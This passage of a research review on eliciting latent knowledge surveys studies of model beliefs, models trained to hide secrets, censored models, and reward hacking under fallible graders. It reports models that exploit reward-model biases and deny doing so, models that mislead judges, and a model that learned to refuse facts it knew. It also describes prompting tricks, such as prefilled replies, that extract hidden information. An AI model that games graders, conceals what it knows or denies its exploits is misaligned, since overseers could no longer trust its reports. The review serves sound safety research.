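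Weaker models were less predictable and more affected by how the prompt was framed. Many needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. These effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined.

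This is good evidence against the claim that capable models have nothing like a definite degree of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions of this kind. It helps less with ELK, because z includes only what affects the answers. A model that always repeated a mistaken expert opinion would fit the equation just as well.

The belief may also belong to a particular run of the model. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A reporter would therefore need to read the state of the run making the decision, since another run of the same model might have reached a different view.

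### Changes of context

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a belief survives when the prompt includes something else the model accepts or has no view on. Their probe comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). It sorts statements into true, false and neither, with claims about invented cities as examples of the last. For a statement P that the probe classifies as true, stability is

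γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over the other statements on the same subject that the probe doesn't classify as false. The threshold t is the lowest probability that the probe assigns to any statement it classifies as true. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers probed the sentence "Given x, P". A statement about a different city should usually make no difference to whether Oslo is in Norway, so a firm belief should score close to 1.

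Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. At 0.71, nearly three in ten added statements push the belief below the threshold. Some of these drops may be probe errors on conditional sentences, and a different method of estimating the probabilities gave scores much closer to 1. Dies and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of beliefs more than the absolute scores.

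They also checked whether the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" could all belong to one coherent set. For any model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of pairs met this condition exactly. But the typical correction needed was small, from 1.5 percentage points for cities to 6.2 for word definitions, so the models were close to coherent.

When a simulated user repeatedly disagreed, less stable beliefs moved more than stable ones of similar strength in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The difference was usually 1 to 3 percentage points and was clearly above zero in only 11 combinations. Consistency under negation and framing improved with capability, but larger models weren't consistently more stable, which suggests that one kind of consistency doesn't guarantee the other.

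Stability also depends on the question, so a model may have a settled belief about one fact but not another. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added material on the same topic that shouldn't affect the answer. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be right. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reports that giving the same answer repeatedly is a poor sign of robust belief. In the four models it tested, beliefs were more stable when the answers to related questions were also consistent with each other.

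Role-play is a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both came from the same character. In the quirky models, by contrast, the output of probes on middle layers had usually matched the true answer even when the model was about to answer as Bob, possibly because Bob is a name attached to a rule, while a conspiracy theorist has a set of opinions that the model has learned to predict from human text.

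These failures show that probes which work on plain statements can't yet be relied on to detect what a model believes while it plays a role, though a better probe might still find the truth in the activations. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

### Reading a direction and changing an answer

To test use, researchers can change an internal state and see whether the answers change as they would if the belief had changed. Many studies take the direction that a probe reads and add it to the activations, which is called steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for one purpose is not the best for the other. They compared a family of directions

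w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction gives more weight to features that separate the groups reliably. When λ is very large, it is simply Δμ.

An example with invented numbers shows why the purposes conflict. Suppose feature A differs by 2 between true and false answers and has a variance of 4 within each group, while feature B differs by 1 and has a variance of 0.25. With λ at 0, the probe gives A a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, because B more reliably separates true answers from false ones. If only A affects the model's output, a shift along the probe's direction has 14 per cent of the effect of an equally long shift along Δμ.

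Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on truthfulness and on whether reviews were positive. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. But when steering with either direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, the best probe's direction moved the models' preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as Δμ did. For reviews, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ.

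Neither an accurate probe nor a weak response to steering is therefore good evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In the invented example, the probe detects truth through B, while the model's answer depends on A. The effect of Δμ suggests that something associated with truth influences answers, but Δμ is an average over many differences between true and false answers, which could include differences in wording or confidence.

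Another result from the same models suggests that beliefs vary in firmness. Sadeghi and Becker pushed the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions they had answered wrongly. They compared unsteady answers, which a model had rarely repeated in five further attempts, with steady ones, which it had given at least four times. The push turned an extra 18 to 44 per cent of the unsteady answers into "I don't know", depending on the model, but only 2 to 5 per cent of the steady ones. Random pushes with the same side effect changed far fewer unsteady answers. This suggests that some wrong answers come from a fairly settled state, while others are little more than guesses.

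### Information that a model can use but not report

In July 2026, Anthropic published stronger evidence about use, though for individual concepts rather than for truth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find the internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word. The researchers measured how small changes to an activation h at layer ℓ affect the final layer, then averaged over positions in the text and 1,000 prompts:

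J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J, combined with the model's output weights, gives each word or part of a word its own direction. At most a few dozen of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The paper calls activations built from such small sets the J-space. The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but it strongly influences what the model can report.

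In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for another sport's brought the new sport into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, which held about 93 per cent of the variation, did so in 5 per cent.

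The model also uses the same states to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. Across 90 questions of this type, replacing the J-space part of the model's representation of the unstated step changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Replacing the rest of the representation did so in 28 per cent, but only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from reaching the J-space.

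But a model can use information without passing it through the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such processing to the brain circuits that adjust posture without a person noticing.

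This is a concrete case of the problem Derek Shiller raised about deciding which representations count as the AI's beliefs. After the exchange, one part of the computation treats the passage as French and another as Spanish. The experiment shows that a reporter could read a state that controls what the model says and miss another that controls what it does. It doesn't show that models normally contradict themselves, because the two parts agree when nobody interferes.

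A second test is more encouraging for ELK. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in the right places, although no character count appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared there and the model's answer was nearly always right. This suggests that asking about at least some information is enough to bring it into a form the model can report.

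Each direction belongs to a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers have extended the method to longer phrases, but it could still miss a concept that people have no words for, which matters for ARC's hardest cases.

### Which requirements current models meet

| Requirement | Where the evidence is good | Where it is weak or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Simple factual statements in most of the models tested | Trivia answers, where a probe passed most mistakes |
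| Consistency | Negation in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct; equivalent decisions in GPT-5.6 Terra | Negation in Llama-2-7B; "or" on some topics; exact probabilities |
| Stability | Locations of cities in most of the 12 open models | Medicines, word definitions and role-play |
| Use | Concepts in multi-step reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Directions that the best truth probes read |

None of these studies tested one model against all four requirements. The evidence about GPT-5.6 Terra comes only from its behaviour, and the evidence about Claude concerns concepts such as "spider", not whether a statement is true. Llama 3.1 8B, in its base or instruct version, has had its internal states tested in the most ways. Probes accurately separate true statements from false ones in this model, and they still work on negated statements for four of six topics. However, the direction in its internal states that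 best separates true from false is not the one that changes its answers most.

The objection that language models have no definite beliefs to elicit is therefore too strong for capable models and ordinary facts. It remains reasonable for small models, for vague or specialised statements, and for models playing a character. For ELK, the most important requirement to test further is probably use, meaning that the model's outputs depend on the state identified as a belief. Such tests might separate a model's own view from its representation of expert opinion. For example, where most programmers are wrong about how a software library behaves, a researcher could alter the state that a probe reads as "true" and check whether the model changes only its prediction of what programmers will say, or also its prediction of what the program will do.

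## Experiments on models that know something and do not say it

ELK presupposes that a model can use a fact and still leave it out of its answers. Researchers have trained language models that do this, and companies have released others that do it when the subject is Chinese politics. But these models were trained to withhold things that people already know, whereas ARC worries about a model that learned its answers from people who couldn't check them.

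### Models trained to keep a secret

To study a secret whose content they knew, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted one. They fine-tuned open models from Google and Meta in three ways:

- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, but won't reveal what the instruction is.
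- A third gives advice that suits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

The researchers then tested whether the models used what they had learned. For example, they told the word model to hint at any word it liked and checked whether it chose the secret one. On tests like this, the models did much better than the originals, and about as well as an original model with the secret written in its prompt.

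A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. The table gives its results for questions that asked directly about the secret, such as "What is my gender?" For the encoded instruction, the figures are scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. The other figures are percentages of correct guesses.

| What the auditor had to go on | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
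|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Also the best activation method for that secret | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Also a reply that the researchers had started | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| Also a message the model wrote as the user | 7 | 97 | 98 |

On two of the three secrets, the prompting methods clearly outperformed the others without using any activations. The researchers either started the assistant's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's next message just after the assistant had refused to tell. Writing as the user may work because the models learned secrecy only for the assistant's side of the conversation. Almost nothing worked on the secret word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one English word, though asking for it in another language helped noticeably.

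The activation methods included the logit lens, which shows what words the activations at a middle layer would predict, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can label. For the secret word, these methods did much better when the auditor asked for a hint than when it asked for the word directly. The auditor guessed the word 42 per cent of the time from the hints alone and 85 per cent of the time with a list of words taken from the activations. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without representing its secret at the time, so these methods have nothing to detect. For the other two secrets, the best activation method scored slightly lower on ordinary questions than on direct ones.

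Planting secrets in models can also make activation methods look better than they are. For an earlier draft, the researchers fine-tuned the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret in general, so activation methods looked unrealistically good at finding the word. The final training data contain ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

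*Activation Oracles* (2025) narrowed the gap by training a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained model beat every earlier activation method on these secrets, and it matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three. On the encoded instruction, it scored only 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier activation method. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned activation oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

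### Chinese models on censored topics

A planted secret may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore used two Chinese models as their developers released them, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They asked the models 90 questions about 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs. They scored the answers against more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, gave repeatedly and another model confirmed.

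Nobody could look up what the Chinese models had learned. But the models sometimes correctly answered questions that they usually answered falsely, which is evidence that they knew the truth. The elicitation methods also contained no information about the censored topics, so any facts they brought out must have come from the models.

The largest gain came from fine-tuning the smaller model on examples of honest behaviour about unrelated subjects. Across ten answers to each question, the original model gave 26 per cent of the facts and the fine-tuned model gave 73 per cent. The test can't show whether the fine-tuned model is withholding the other 27 per cent or never learned them.

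Two kinds of prompt also worked well. The first put 16 questions with truthful answers before the real question. Putting unrelated chat there helped too, so this method may mostly weaken the model's tendency to censor. The second dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasts a censored Chinese AI with an "Unbiased AI". Both prompts also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every false answer. Having the model write the user's next message, which had worked best on the planted secrets, made the answers less honest.

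The document probably works by changing which speaker the model simulates. The training text must have included plenty of writing by people who would state these facts, so the model could predict what an unbiased speaker would say.

The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answer but attributed it to another model, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Linear probes did worse than this self-assessment on the larger model and about as well on the smaller one, while using less compute. Sparse autoencoders did not clearly help. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its own last answer contained mistakes, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

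### A second persona that reviews the answers

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to audit a model on which direct questions failed completely. Other researchers had trained the model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit invented biases in how a reward model scores its answers and to deny doing so. For example, it inserts the populations of countries because it has learned that this earns a higher score. A reader may notice the figures but cannot tell why they are there.

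Dietz and colleagues trained extra weights that they switch on only after the model has answered. With these weights active, the model takes on a second persona that reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. The training examples covered many kinds of misconduct but none of the invented biases.

| Reviewer | Biased answers it caught | Clean answers it passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% | 50% |
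| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Second persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The written reviews are the best evidence that the persona used knowledge from inside the model. They often mentioned the invented bias, and many mentioned the fictional study behind it. Even when it had no answer to review, the persona could often list several of its biases.

The lead over ordinary Llama is harder to interpret, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. The best version reprocesses the conversation with the extra weights switched on, so it doesn't read the exact activations that produced the answer. Versions that kept those activations averaged 85 and 87 per cent.

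A form of ARC's problem also applies to the persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews it learned from, so it might learn to predict what Claude would write instead of reporting what the model knows. To estimate how far this happens, Dietz and colleagues paired answers with the wrong system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when a Gemma model reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when Gemma learned from and reviewed a Qwen model's answers, where it had no reasoning of its own to recall. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call this split approximate, and it assumes that clues in the text are equally useful for both models' answers.

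The persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case there would be nothing to elicit. In a comparison on a different model, Qwen3-14B, the persona was 90.6 per cent accurate on topics outside the training data, and linear probes were 81.0 per cent accurate.

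### Withheld facts and uncheckable facts

Asking the models directly worked poorly in all three studies, but reading their activations was seldom the best alternative. An unusual prompt or some extra training usually worked better, because the models could already put the facts into words and had only learned not to. These studies tested facts that the models withheld, whereas ELK is about facts that the people giving the rewards don't know and can't check.

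| | Withheld facts | Uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewards | Denying or avoiding something that people know | Answers that look right to people who can't check them |
| Whether the model can already state the fact | Usually | Perhaps not |
| What elicitation has to do | Get past a learned habit of silence | Connect the model's representation to words |
| How researchers can choose a method | By comparing its results with the known answer | Without any known answers in the hard cases |

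Getting a model to reveal facts it withholds is therefore weak evidence that the same methods work on facts humans can't check. A human simulator in the SmartVault says that the diamond is there rather than refusing to discuss it, and its training never connected the predictor's representation of the theft with the word "gone". If researchers start its reply with "The truth is that the diamond is", the most likely continuation is still "in the vault". Prompting the model to answer as a more candid speaker has the same limitation, since nobody has written about a theft that no human understands.

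The researchers also used the answers to choose their methods. Casademunt and colleagues tried out settings on ten spare questions, and Dietz and colleagues reported the best of two to four instructions to the persona. The results of Cywiński and colleagues suggest how much the choice of method can matter. Descriptions of autoencoder features scored 87 on the user's gender, where guessing would score 50, but only 26 on the encoded instruction. A list of words from the activations scored 58 on gender and 52 on the instruction. Someone who didn't know the secrets would have had no obvious way to tell which method to trust for which model.

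These studies show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to information it is using, which is a premise of ELK. They don't show that ordinary training produces such a gap when nobody is trying to create one.

### Answers learned from fallible graders

Closer evidence comes from models whose graders make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval raised approval but not necessarily accuracy, and that people became worse at spotting the models' mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems with a language model as judge and no reference answers. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. However, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that across 12 pairings of judge and model, more skilled judges tended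 to end up less mistaken.

None of these findings shows that the models knew the right answers. In Zhou's experiment, the models answered with little or no reasoning, so they may never have worked out the correct result. A model that gives a persuasive wrong answer because it can't find the right one has no latent knowledge to elicit.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide better evidence of knowledge in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem, just as ARC's two reporters have the same loss on correctly labelled cases. On a test with the options shuffled, Qwen2.5-3B often reasoned to the right number but then chose the wrong option, usually A. A numerical check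 found this on 19 per cent of questions and an AI judge found it on 66 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain. It was rare in the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 14 billion parameters.

Here the model's answer did not match what it knew, even though no one had trained it to conceal anything. However, the grader never made a mistake, and anyone could read the right number in the model's written reasoning.

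Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, combined a fallible judge with a check on what the model knew. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer that the judge accepted scored 1, a rejected answer scored 0, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, and Llama 3.1 8B answered these twelve correctly. A strict judge, itself a language model, rejected eleven of those answers. Answering these questions therefore scored 1/12, or about 0.08, on average, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know".

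After training, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It even refused to name Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had got right in all 32 attempts before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named the right capital in 94 per cent of the cases it had refused. They also set the verdicts on the twelve training answers by hand, changing nothing else. With a more lenient grader, refusals rose from 5 per cent when it accepted all twelve answers to 90 per cent when it rejected them all.

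So a grader's mistakes can create a gap between what a model knows and what it says, as ARC feared. But ARC describes a model that gives false answers the judge believes, whereas Llama withheld true ones. Llama also didn't simulate the judge accurately, since it refused 62 to 95 per cent of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

The false answers that judges rewarded mostly didn't spread beyond the questions on which the model had learned them. A judge accepted wrong answers from its own student more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. This is mildly reassuring, though it may apply only to mistakes without a simple pattern. When a grader rewarded long answers, the preference for length spread to new questions in all eight runs, and the doubts about former states spread too.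 A grader who is always fooled by a certain kind of fake also makes a mistake with a pattern, and Yue and Vance's results on individual wrong answers don't show that the effects of such a mistake would be limited to the training questions.

### What a closer experiment would need

An experiment on facts that people cannot check would need a grader that approves wrong answers according to a rule the model can learn. Harris and colleagues used such a rule when they rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong sums, but people can check sums. The facts should also be missing from human text, and the researchers would need evidence that the model still knows them after training.

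A simulated warehouse could meet these conditions. Suppose researchers train a model to predict the warehouse's records, such as how much fuel a forklift uses to move each crate. Thieves sometimes swap the goods in a crate for something lighter. This changes the later records, so the model has to represent the swap to predict them well. The graders see only the packing list and a camera picture. They reward the model's answers to the question "Are the original goods still in the crate?", and one kind of swap always fools them. In one version, the training questions include such swaps, while in another they include only swaps the graders can detect, so every label is correct.

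The researchers would then ask about new crates. If the model's answer is that the goods are still there, but it forecasts the fuel use for a lighter crate, the answer is false and the model has the kind of latent knowledge that ARC describes. One team could keep the list of swapped crates while another chose an elicitation method without seeing the list. If writing the start of the model's reply or adding a second persona still revealed the swaps, the successes with withheld facts would be much stronger evidence than they are now.
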